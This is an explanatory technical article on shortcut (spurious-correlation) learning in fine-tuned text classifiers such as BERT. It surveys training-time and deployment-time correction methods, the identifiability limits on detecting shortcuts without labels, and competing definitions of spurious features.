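# Correcting shortcuts in deployed text encoders without training data or shortcut labels

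## Text encoders, shortcuts and what is missing after deployment

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as toxic or harmless for a comment, or spam or genuine for an email. Many classifiers use a text encoder, a neural network such as Google's BERT that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers). A small final layer then predicts the label from those vectors. The classifier learns to use whatever features predict the label in its training data, and some of those features are accidents of how people collected the data. A feature that predicts the label in training but not reliably in use is a shortcut, which much of the literature calls a spurious correlation. Most methods for removing shortcuts use the training data, so someone who has only the finished model and no record of which words are false cues has far fewer options.

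### From text to label

The encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. At this stage a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. A stack of layers then updates each vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so that by the last layer "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. The model then averages the token vectors, or takes the vector of a special marker at the start, to get one vector z for the whole text. A final classification layer multiplies z by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and converts the resulting scores Wz + b into one probability per label. In DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, z has 768 entries, so a classification layer for three labels holds about 2,300 numbers, compared with tens of millions in the encoder.

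Developers rarely train all of this from scratch. They take a base model, which has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words, attach a new final layer, and continue training on labelled examples of their task, usually letting every weight change. This second stage is called fine-tuning. It ordinarily minimises the average error over the training examples (empirical risk minimisation), which does not restrict which features the model uses.

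### Two shortcuts

Toxicity detection is the first standard case. CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, which crowdworkers labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as Black, Muslim or female. Test-set counts in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying how models fail on new data, show that about 32% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with about 9% of those that mention Christians. The training data has similar proportions. An identity term therefore helps predict the label, although mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on this data in the ordinary way. The model correctly classified 96.3% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians, but only 74.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Black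 people.

The second case comes from natural language inference, where the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The usual dataset is MNLI, also written MultiNLI. Crowdworkers wrote its second sentences, and they often used a negation word to write a contradiction. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) marked every example whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the paper's 206,175 training examples, only 1,521 were entailments with such a word. Training on this data does little to teach a model that "No seats were free" follows from "Every seat was taken", and encourages it to label the pair a contradiction.

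These two correlations probably have different origins. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how a dataset was sampled. The negation cue comes mostly from sampling, since it reflects how crowdworkers carried out a writing task. The identity cue is plausibly a mixture, because some groups do attract more abuse online. The survey also notes that which features are relevant depends on the task, so even a strong correlation that exists in the world can be the wrong basis for a decision.

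Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way. The model classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, but only 65.7% in the worst group of the test set. It had apparently memorised the exceptions to the shortcut and kept using the shortcut on new examples. Good accuracy on the training data, including the exceptions, is therefore no evidence that a shortcut is absent.

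### Distribution shift and worst-group accuracy

A shortcut causes few visible errors while new text resembles the training data. The errors appear under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, isolate the part of the shift that concerns shortcuts. In their definition, the frequency of each label and the way the label shapes the relevant wording stay fixed. Only P(S | Y), the frequency of the shortcut S within each label Y, may change, and it may take any value. If an MNLI model is applied to contracts, where "no" and "never" appear in all kinds of clauses, P(negation | neutral) rises and negation stops working as a cue. Real deployments also bring new topics and vocabulary, which this definition leaves out.

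To see the problem before the shift happens, researchers divide a test set into groups, one for each combination of shortcut and label, and report the model's accuracy on its worst group. Here are four of the six MNLI groups, with the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for BERT after ordinary training.

| Second sentence contains a negation word | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
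| Yes | Contradiction | 94.5% |
| No | Contradiction | 77.0% |
| No | Neutral | 81.8% |
| Yes | Neutral | 67.9% |

Accuracy was 17.5 points higher with a negation word than without one when the correct answer was "contradiction", and 13.9 points lower when it was "neutral". For entailment, the drop was smaller, from 86.1% without a negation word to 80.4% with one. Average accuracy on the whole test set was 82.4%, which does not reflect these differences. Worst-group accuracy was 67.9%. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below 67.9%, however the proportions change, as long as the text within each group stays the same.

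Worst-group accuracy depends on more than reliance on a shortcut, though, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that a particular word caused it. Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on CivilComments in the ordinary way and got 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Much of that gap came from the rarity of toxic comments in general. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, without using identity labels, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Some groups may also be harder to classify, for instance because annotators disagree more about them.

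### Remedies that act during training

Most remedies are applied during training. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. With early stopping, it raised the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model on MNLI from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Without early stopping, the model still memorised the data and the gain shrank to under a point. Group DRO needs the full training set and a shortcut label for every example, recording which shortcut, if any, is present.

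Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs far fewer shortcut labels. It trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count several times (six times for both text datasets). The mistakes tend to be the cases where the shortcut misleads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6% on MNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. The method needs the training set and shortcut labels on a smaller validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose settings such as the length of the first training run. On Waterbirds, an image benchmark, choosing the settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%.

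Last-layer retraining takes much less computation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) leaves the encoder unchanged and refits only the final layer on a small set of examples where the shortcut does not hold. This assumes that ordinary training has already put the useful features into the vectors and only weighted them badly. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the method needs a small dataset balanced across the groups, which someone has to label.

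Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with only the shortcut changed and the label kept, such as a nurse's biography with "he" in place of "she". It needs the training data and a shortcut that someone can name and edit. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without a named shortcut. It scores how much each token contributed to a prediction (its attribution), masks the tokens with the highest scores, and penalises the model during training if its prediction changes. On HANS, a test set where word overlap between the two sentences is misleading, BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on ordinary MNLI test data. The method still needs the whole labelled training set.

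Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no shortcut labels, but the training data must be divided into environments, such as formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the shortcut varies in strength. The method tries to learn features for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever rescaling the model's output scores would improve the fit in some environment, since this suggests that the features relate to the label differently across environments.

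IRM performed poorly on text for some years. Koh and colleagues tried it on CivilComments, using groups built from the label and mentions of Black identity, and found no significant gain over simple reweighting. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which IRM works. They planted or strengthened shortcuts in three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots) by three mechanisms. They then built two training environments in which the shortcut was predictive to different degrees, and tested on data where the link between shortcut and label was the opposite of that in training. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. In one of the book-review experiments, ordinary training scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. On data that resembled the training set, IRM lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7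 points.

Results were more mixed when the inserted shortcut was a more meaningful cue, the name of a well-known actor. A strong penalty cut the gap between helpful and misleading names from 29.6 points to 5.5, but overall accuracy on the shifted test data fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. If the shortcut is equally strong in both environments, IRM cannot detect it and amounts to ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the DistilBERT encoder frozen and trained only the final layer, so it is still unknown whether the gains carry over to fully fine-tuned encoders. IRM on text seems to work when someone can arrange the environments to expose the shortcut, which takes either luck or some prior idea of what the shortcut is.

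### What the holder of a deployed model still has

After deployment, these inputs are often gone or were never available. The model may come from a third party who published the weights without the data, or who offers only a paid interface. According to Matton and colleagues, users of large language models often lack labelled training data, access to weights and computing power. The data may also have been private from the start. A hospital, for example, may be free to release a classifier of clinical notes but not the notes themselves. Or the developer may have deleted the data when a retention period ran out. Surviving data can be out of date. Most of the CivilComments texts date from within a single year, and Koh and colleagues point out that what people regard as toxic can change within months.

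Shortcut labels may be missing even when the training data has been kept, because people can only label a shortcut they already suspect. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be hard in real applications. Li and colleagues note that people can identify only a limited number of a dataset's biases from prior knowledge, so a model corrected for a known shortcut may still use others.

Group DRO, Just Train Twice, IRM, and masking and augmentation during training cannot be used in their original form without the training set. Last-layer retraining is still possible, but only if the model's holder has the weights and can label a new balanced sample. New unlabelled text does not replace the training set, because the model and such text are not generally enough to determine which of the model's cues are spurious.

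Holders of a deployed text encoder differ widely in what they still have. Matton and colleagues, who work with generative language models used as classifiers, assume that the user can query the model, has a second model that edits text and a batch of unlabelled texts, and can name the shortcut. They also use the probability that a generative model assigns to the text itself, which a BERT-style classifier does not ordinarily return. Someone who downloaded an open encoder may have all its weights but not know which shortcut to suspect. A holder may have any combination of the following resources.

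| Resource | What the holder can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: send a text, receive a label or probabilities | Compare predictions on texts that differ in one word; average predictions over several versions of a text | The model's internal vectors and weights stay hidden and fixed |
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | Compute attributions from gradients, inspect vectors, edit weights, train a small set of added weights, replace the final layer | Which of the features inside are shortcuts |
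| Weights of the base model, before fine-tuning | Compare the two models to see what fine-tuning changed | Whether a given change was a useful lesson or a shortcut |
| Unlabelled deployment text | See which tokens occur now and how predictions vary with them; adjust the model to the new text | Whether the predictions are correct |
| A second language model that can edit text | Produce counterfactual edits, versions of a text in which only the shortcut differs | Whether each edit really left the rest of the meaning alone |
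| A named suspect, such as a word or an attribute like gender | Aim tests and edits at it; sort deployment text by its presence | Shortcuts that nobody has thought of |
| A few labels on new text | Estimate accuracy by group; refit the final layer if the weights are available | Rare groups, for which a small sample may hold almost no examples |

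## What cannot be worked out without training data or labels

A classifier's weights and unlabelled deployment text are not enough to determine whether a feature still goes with the correct label. Recovering the training set might not help either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that two causal models can produce exactly the same labelled training data but disagree about which feature is stable, meaning that it keeps its relation to the label when conditions change. No procedure can distinguish the two models using that data alone. Separating shortcuts from stable features therefore requires side information from another source.

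### The impossibility result

In Lin and colleagues' setting, every input X combines invariant features X_v with spurious features X_s, and both can be recovered from X. The invariant features directly cause the label through Y = g(X_v, ε), where g is a fixed function and ε is random noise independent of X_v. The data come from several environments, and the relation between X_s and Y may differ between them. The learner sees the pooled pairs of inputs and labels, but not which environment each pair came from.

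Under these assumptions, plus a mild technical condition on X_s, there is always a second causal model that gives the same pooled distribution and counts at least one of the original spurious features as invariant. The proof swaps the roles of the features. In the simplest case, with a single invariant feature, it treats X_s as the cause, draws the label from P(Y | X_s), and then draws the old invariant feature from P(X_v | Y, X_s). Multiplying the terms gives

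P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y),

which is the distribution the learner started with. The argument concerns the distribution itself and not a sample from it, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of coloured handwritten digits. In the pooled training data, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour 85%. In one version of the dataset, the label depends on shape, and colour is a spurious cue that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other version, the label depends on colour, and shape is the spurious cue, matching the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Shape, colour and label have the same pooled distribution in both versions. At test time, the spurious cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

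| Method | Receives the true environments | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses an ordinarily trained model to infer the environments, then looks for features that are stable across them. It relied on shape in both datasets, which beat ordinary training by more than 50 points on the standard dataset but lost to it by more than 60 on the other. Testing on the standard dataset alone would have suggested that EIIL had solved the problem.

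Despite the theorem, people can still make reasonable guesses about shortcuts by using knowledge from outside the data. For example, a person who knows what "toxic" means can see that the word "Muslim" should not decide the label. The theorem's conclusion depends little on the direction of causation. Lin and colleagues assume that the features cause the label, which fits an annotator reacting to a comment. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) assumes that the label causes the shortcuts and reaches the same limit: two causal models can agree on all the training data and disagree on every group of inputs where some shortcut contradicts the label.

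### Two worlds that look the same in deployment

The theorem covers only training data. The holder of a deployed model may have unlabelled text from after the shift, which could in principle contain the missing information. An invented example, not taken from Lin and colleagues, shows that such text does not always contain it.

Suppose each text has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the two labels are equally common. In training, each feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the features are independent given the label. In deployment, one feature's match rate drops to 10% while the other's stays at 90%. The feature that drops is A in world 1 and B in world 2.

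The training data is the same in both worlds, so the trained model is the same too. If the model fits the data well, it gives A and B equal weight, so its confidence is 98.8% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. The unlabelled deployment texts are also the same in both worlds. A and B disagree in 82% of these texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), up from 18% in training (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

| | Share of training texts | Share of deployment texts | A matches the label, world 1 | A matches the label, world 2 |
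|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 82% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B disagree | 18% | 82% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The holder can therefore see that something changed, but not what. Trusting A alone gives 10% accuracy in world 1 and 90% in world 2, and trusting B gives the reverse. For any rule that uses only A and B, the accuracies in the two worlds add up to 100%, so no rule can beat 50% in both. The original model scores 50% in each if it breaks ties at random. Even on the texts where it is 98.8% confident, it is right only half the time. The true situation might be neither of these worlds, since A and B would also disagree on 82% of texts if A never matched the label and B matched it 82% of the time.

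A single correct label on a text where A and B disagree shifts the odds between the worlds by 81 to 1, because the label matches B with probability 98.8% in world 1 and 1.2% in world 2. A label on a text where A and B agree doesn't shift the odds, because each possible label has the same probability in both worlds. If annotators get 5% of labels wrong, the 81 to 1 shift falls to about 15 to 1. A real model has many candidate features and needs more labels, but the missing information can still be quite small.

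### What side information has to do

Lin and colleagues also worked out what could replace the missing record of environments. They split the data using an extra variable Z that comes with each example, such as its date or location. Given some technical assumptions, their method finds the invariant features if two conditions hold. First, once the invariant features are known, no split based on Z may add information about the label. Second, every spurious feature's relation to the label must differ between the groups in at least one split based on Z. The method can fail if either condition is violated.

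The first condition rules out a split that uniquely encodes the label, or the pair of input and label. It also rules out a Z that itself helps predict the label. In an experiment on classifying land cover from satellite data, Lin and colleagues got 66.1% accuracy on a new continent using location as Z, and 62.5% using climate variables, which contain information about what grows there.

The method still trains on labelled examples, so it is of limited use after deployment. Date stamps on unlabelled text would show when the disagreements between A and B rose from 18% to 82%, but not which feature to distrust. For methods that average predictions over edited versions of a text, the best weights depend on the training distribution, and Matton and colleagues note that these weights generally cannot be worked out from the model and unlabelled text.

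Every label-free method must depend on at least one assumption, stated or not, about what shortcuts look like. EIIL, for example, works only if the ordinary model it starts from relies heavily on the spurious feature. For text, four assumptions can replace the missing information: the shortcut is simpler than the valid evidence, it sits in single tokens, the model learns it late in fine-tuning, or a person or a language model can name it. Each assumption provides a way to choose between features A and B by supposing that they differ in some visible way. The correction is right only if that difference identifies the unstable feature.

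### Assuming that the shortcut is simpler

Many methods assume that a network learns shortcuts before core features (those that should decide the label) because shortcuts are simpler. Just Train Twice relies on this assumption when it treats a briefly trained model's mistakes as cases where the shortcut misleads. Some theory supports the assumption. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses a two-layer network and proves that its early output depends almost entirely on the shortcut if the shortcut is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition, in which the shortcut must be both frequent and stronger than the core feature.

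In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial data, varying the complexity of the core and spurious features separately. When the features built up in steps, from easy terms to harder ones, the networks learned both features at the same time. Methods that rely on a separate early phase of shortcut learning can then fail completely, as Qiu and colleagues show with a counterexample.

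The assumption also fails when the valid evidence is simple. Colour is arguably simpler than shape, and EIIL did badly when colour was the right basis for the label. In sentiment classification, the word "awful" is a very simple cue, and the model should use it.

The order in which a model learns is visible only during training, so someone who has only the finished model must judge simplicity from its final weights and predictions.

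### Assuming that the shortcut sits in single tokens

*RAZOR* (2024) removes bias by rewriting texts. It relies on the observation that shortcuts take up much less of a sentence than the remaining tokens. In its running example, the terms "Spielberg" and "New York Subway" mislead a classifier. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same assumption at deployment in *Models Know Their Shortcuts*. Their method, Shortcut Guardrail, uses attribution to find the suspect tokens without the training data or advance knowledge of the shortcut.

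Some shortcuts can't be traced to particular words. A model trained on MNLI may predict entailment because the two sentences share many words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) confirmed that BERT and the related encoder RoBERTa both use patterns of this kind. Each shared word may be harmless by itself, and hiding one barely changes the overlap. Shortcuts based on text length or capitalisation raise the same problem.

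A more basic difficulty is that valid evidence often sits in single tokens too, and attribution scores do not show whether a prediction should depend on a token. If A and B were two words, the model in the example would give them equal weight, and attribution would give them equal scores on average. The assumption therefore narrows the search to tokens, but choosing between tokens still requires other information.

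### Assuming that the shortcut comes late in fine-tuning

If a model learned its task first and its shortcuts afterwards, undoing the last part of fine-tuning would remove the shortcuts. The closest published method chooses which changes to undo by their size rather than their timing. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights, decompose the difference into components ordered by size, and discard the small ones. They hypothesize that the large components capture the dominant patterns of the task, while the small ones capture weaker and less consistent regularities, including many shortcuts.

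Sun and Troitskii tested three generative language models used as classifiers on four tasks. Discarding small components narrowed the gap between groups in every case and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. This is only indirect evidence that the shortcut lies in those components, because Sun and Troitskii inferred its location from the effect of removing them. They accept that some of the improvement may come simply from moving the model back towards its base.

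When a shortcut is the main thing a model learned in fine-tuning, it is not among the minor changes and can't be separated from the rest. In one constructed case, a marker appeared in every negative film review in the training data and in no positive one, so it predicted the label perfectly. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% on balanced test data. Discarding components raised this to about 87%, but only by undoing the fine-tuning, since the base model already scored about 87%.

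Most of the evidence on timing suggests that networks learn shortcuts faster than other features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which the remaining error along a feature shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the training data expresses the feature. In the linear networks they analysed, a feature shared by a large cluster of examples has a larger λ. Shortcuts in a biased dataset are typically such features, so the network learns them faster, and they also keep more influence after training. Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in nonlinear image models.

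None of this was measured on fine-tuned text encoders, and the order of learning is different from the size of a weight change, so the result does not refute Sun and Troitskii. It does make it risky to assume by default that shortcuts are learned late. When trained on MNLI, BERT eventually fitted almost all the exceptions to the negation cue. If it did so towards the end of training, undoing the late changes would remove what it learned about the exceptions and leave the shortcut in place.

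### Assuming that someone can name the shortcut

The most direct way to replace the missing information is to ask a person. Matton and colleagues' method also requires that person to list the shortcut's possible values, such as the genders that a biography might mention. In the two-world example, someone who knows that A has become unreliable can switch to B and get 90% accuracy, but they get only 10% if they blame the wrong feature.

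Language models can suggest shortcuts that a person has not thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model unlabelled training examples and ask it for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The pipeline keeps the patterns that are associated with a label and edits them out of texts to see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

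Both checks matter because a model may not use every cue in the data. In MNLI, "never" is associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86), but that does not by itself establish that a given model uses it. The editing test confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns for BERT and only 6 for RoBERTa. Checking whether a pattern is associated with a label requires labelled training data. Without that data, the holder of a deployed model can still use the editing test to establish that the model uses a pattern, but has to rely on the language model's judgement that the pattern is spurious.

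Alavi studied retraining a model on automatically edited examples after a second model has checked that each edit preserved the label-relevant content. In a simplified linear model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for individual groups. This can happen when the edits remove the influence of a shortcut that favored the correct label and had been outweighing another that favored the wrong one.

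Wrongly accepted edits do more damage when the edits miss some shortcuts. Suppose the core feature matches the label with probability p and one missed shortcut matches it with probability q. The tolerable share of wrong edits is then (p − q)/(2p − 1), according to Alavi. For p = 0.95 and q = 0.9 this is about 5.6%, compared with 50% when the edits cover every shortcut. Alavi also derives a bound on a model's error that accounts for the checker's mistakes. The bound holds only for the kinds of change that the accepted edits can produce, so it does not cover a shortcut that neither a person nor a language model proposed.

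## Why correction is harder for words than for images

It is often easy to tell which changes to an image preserve its correct label. A photo of a cow still shows a cow if someone crops it, blurs it slightly, shifts its colours or replaces the field with a beach. A correction method can therefore make many versions of one picture and suspect a shortcut when the model's output changes. Far fewer changes to a sentence are safe, because a single word can reverse its meaning. There are exceptions, since some text shortcuts are trivial to delete and some image shortcuts are hard to isolate.

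### What image methods can assume

Some image shortcuts occupy a region that can be covered. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes text, markers and medical equipment in the corners of chest X-rays, which can become shortcuts if they happen to correlate with a diagnosis. Covering a corner usually leaves the lungs visible.

A method can also assume that the shortcut is in the background, without knowing what it is. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Model Generalization*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, on pictures of spiders and crabs. CLIP classified only about 42% of spiders on beaches correctly. When a second model cut out the animal and discarded the background, accuracy rose to 90%. CLIP had evidently learned what spiders look like, but the beach had more influence on its classifications. The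 correction required only the assumption, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge, that the background is more likely than the foreground to be irrelevant.

Such assumptions have exceptions. Colour is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a car, but it helps to identify a strawberry.

### How TACT removes a shortcut

TACT (test-time adaptation by causal trimming) shows what a method can do with label-preserving changes. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, designed it for a model whose training data is unavailable. It needs access to the model's internal vectors and final layer, but not to correct labels. For each new input, it works as follows:

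1. TACT makes many altered copies of the input, using changes that should vary the shortcut and preserve the label-relevant content. For a tissue image, the copies might differ in stain colour.
2. The model turns the original and the copies into vectors. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these vectors vary most. Since the copies should differ only in irrelevant ways, TACT takes the top m directions, e₁ to e_m, to represent the shortcut.
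3. TACT subtracts the original vector's component along each of those directions: ẑ = z − Σᵢ (z · eᵢ)eᵢ, summing from i = 1 to m.
4. It trims each label's weight vector, a row of the matrix W in the final layer, in the same way, and keeps a running average of the trimmed weight vectors over all the inputs so far.
5. It predicts the label whose averaged weight vector gives the highest dot product with ẑ.

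The averaging in step 4 matters because ẑ has no component left along the directions removed for that input, so trimming the weights along those directions wouldn't change the scores for ẑ. Averaging adds directions found for other inputs, which makes the correction less dependent on one noisy estimate.

Suppose the correct score is positive, the removed directions contribute −3 and everything else contributes +2. Trimming then corrects the original score of −1 to +2. But if the removed directions contribute +3 and the rest −2, trimming changes a correct score of +1 to an incorrect −2. The method therefore depends on the removed directions holding little of the valid evidence, and on the model having learned enough valid evidence to predict correctly without them. The altered copies are meant to ensure the first condition, but the unlabelled data can't confirm that they do.

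Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested TACT on images, audio and text.

| Dataset | What the altered copies varied | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tissue images from different hospitals | Stain colour | Accuracy | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet-R, artistic and other renditions of objects | General image changes | Accuracy | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photos | General image changes | Accuracy | 63.0% | 63.3% |
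| Birdcalls, recordings from different habitats | Colours of the sound's spectrogram | Macro F1 | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| CivilComments, online comments | Mentions of demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 55.4% | 71.8% |

Choosing the alterations is difficult even for images. On Camelyon17, a generic set of random changes raised accuracy to 79.7%, well above the result for changing stain colour, which had been the informed choice. Colour changes did not help on ImageNet-R and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by about a point. The paper recommends testing the alterations on a small labelled sample. Its own experiments chose the number of copies and the number of removed directions by oracle selection, keeping the settings that scored best against the correct labels. Gains will probably be smaller without labels. TACT worked best with at least 128 copies per input, which multiplies the computation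 needed for each prediction.

The largest gain in the table was on a text model, DistilBERT, but the alterations were unusually convenient. ChatGPT wrote 20 harmless sentences for each of four themes (gender, sexuality, religion and race), such as "This is a post about Black and White communities." TACT placed randomly chosen sentences before or after each comment. This varied the identity terms without deleting or replacing any of the comment's own words, so it would not normally change whether the comment was toxic.

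Liu, Qiao and colleagues had to know that identity terms were the shortcut before they could write those sentences. Even when the shortcut is known, an added sentence can change the meaning of the text around it. A comment such as "They get everywhere and we need to be rid of them" is harmless under an article about rats, but not straight after a sentence about Muslims and Christians. An equivalent change is hard to think of for negation words in MNLI, because inserting "not" into a sentence usually changes what can be inferred from it.

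### When a shortcut token is also evidence

The same token can be a shortcut in one text and decisive in another. A film's title should not normally affect the sentiment of a review, so the title *Titanic* becomes a shortcut if reviews of that film happen to be positive in the training data. But in a review that calls another film as good as *Titanic*, the title expresses the praise. A list of forbidden tokens that included the title would remove the shortcut but also lose this praise.

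Deleting a token can change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. Removing "No" from "No seats were free" leaves "seats were free", which is fluent but means the opposite. Removing the name from "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves a stray possessive, and the model's output may change because of the odd grammar as well as the missing name. Replacing the name with another one keeps the sentence natural, but the new name may have associations too. Covering a corner of an X-ray also produces an unusual image, but it doesn't change what the lungs show.

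A small invented classifier, not taken from any published study, shows how this can mislead a correction. It gives a short film review the score

1.5a + 2v(1 − 2n),

and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Here a is 1 if the review contains a certain actor's name and 0 otherwise, v is the adjective's valence (1 for "good", −1 for "bad"), and n is 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The name is the shortcut. The factor (1 − 2n) reverses the adjective's contribution when "not" is present, so the classifier handles negation properly.

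The score for "[Name]'s film is not bad" is 1.5 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 3.5. Removing a token means setting its variable to zero. Here is how the score changes for this review and two others, with "dull" given a valence of −0.5.

| Review | Score | Change without the name | Change without "not" | Change without the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Name]'s film is not bad | 3.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
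| [Name]'s film is not good | −0.5 | −1.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| [Name]'s film is dull | 0.5 | −1.5 | | +1.0 |

In the "not bad" review, the name is the shortcut, but it contributes least. A method that masks the token supporting the prediction most would mask "not", which lowers the score to −0.5 and turns a correct positive prediction into a wrong negative one. Masking the name instead would leave the score at 2.0 and the prediction correct. In the "dull" review, the classifier wrongly predicts "positive" because of the name, which is the only token supporting that prediction, so the same method would mask it and correct the error. Whether the method works depends on the rest of the sentence, even though the shortcut has the same weight in both reviews.

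Averaging a word's effect over many reviews does not solve the problem. If "not" appears equally often before "good" and "bad", its average effect is zero, yet removing it changes the prediction in both reviews that contain it. Only the name has the same effect in every row, partly because the formula adds it separately and lets the other two variables interact. In a longer review, "superb" might also raise the score by about the same amount wherever it appears. Methods that score tokens by attribution therefore have to deal with effects that cancel out in the average and with legitimate words whose effects are as constant as a shortcut's.

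### What counts as spurious in language

The example assumed that the name is spurious and "not bad" is evidence. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish spurious features from evidence, and their answers imply different corrections.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single feature should give any information about the label. With two labels, this means P(Y = 1 | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review by itself, because it can occur under negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor. A competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine.

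Real datasets fall far short of this standard, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose dataset builders discard a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draw a new one. Among the remaining texts with that word, the share of positive labels is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% if r is 0 and about 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that share unchanged but makes its deviation from 50% easier to detect. For example, a share of 52% is 0.4 standard errors from 50% in 100 texts and 4 standard errors in 10,000.

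Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI. They found that a very large number of words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", were significantly linked to a label. These links also affected a trained model, ALBERT, which is a compact relative of BERT. When given single-word inputs, ALBERT assigned contradiction a probability that was on average 12.5 points higher for the words most strongly linked to contradiction in the data than for weakly linked words.

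If all of these words are spurious, correcting a deployed classifier would mean correcting for nearly the whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues do not ask for that. They accept that relying on "amazing" is sensible if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, and object to it only when the goal is to measure linguistic competence. Most people who deploy a classifier want accurate classification, so for them a word's correlation with the label is not enough to make it a shortcut.

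Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that such correlations should not all be treated alike. Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive restaurant reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also does not change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. On this view, the correlations worth removing are those where a feature predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it.

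He worked this out for three-part sentences such as "the pizza / wasn't / delicious". Half of them are about pizza and half about sushi. A number α, between −1 and 1, controls how strongly pizza goes with positive sentiment, so that a pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6 that probability is 80%, although changing the food never changes the sentiment. Rebalancing the data so that α = 0 removes this correlation without depriving the model of any real evidence.

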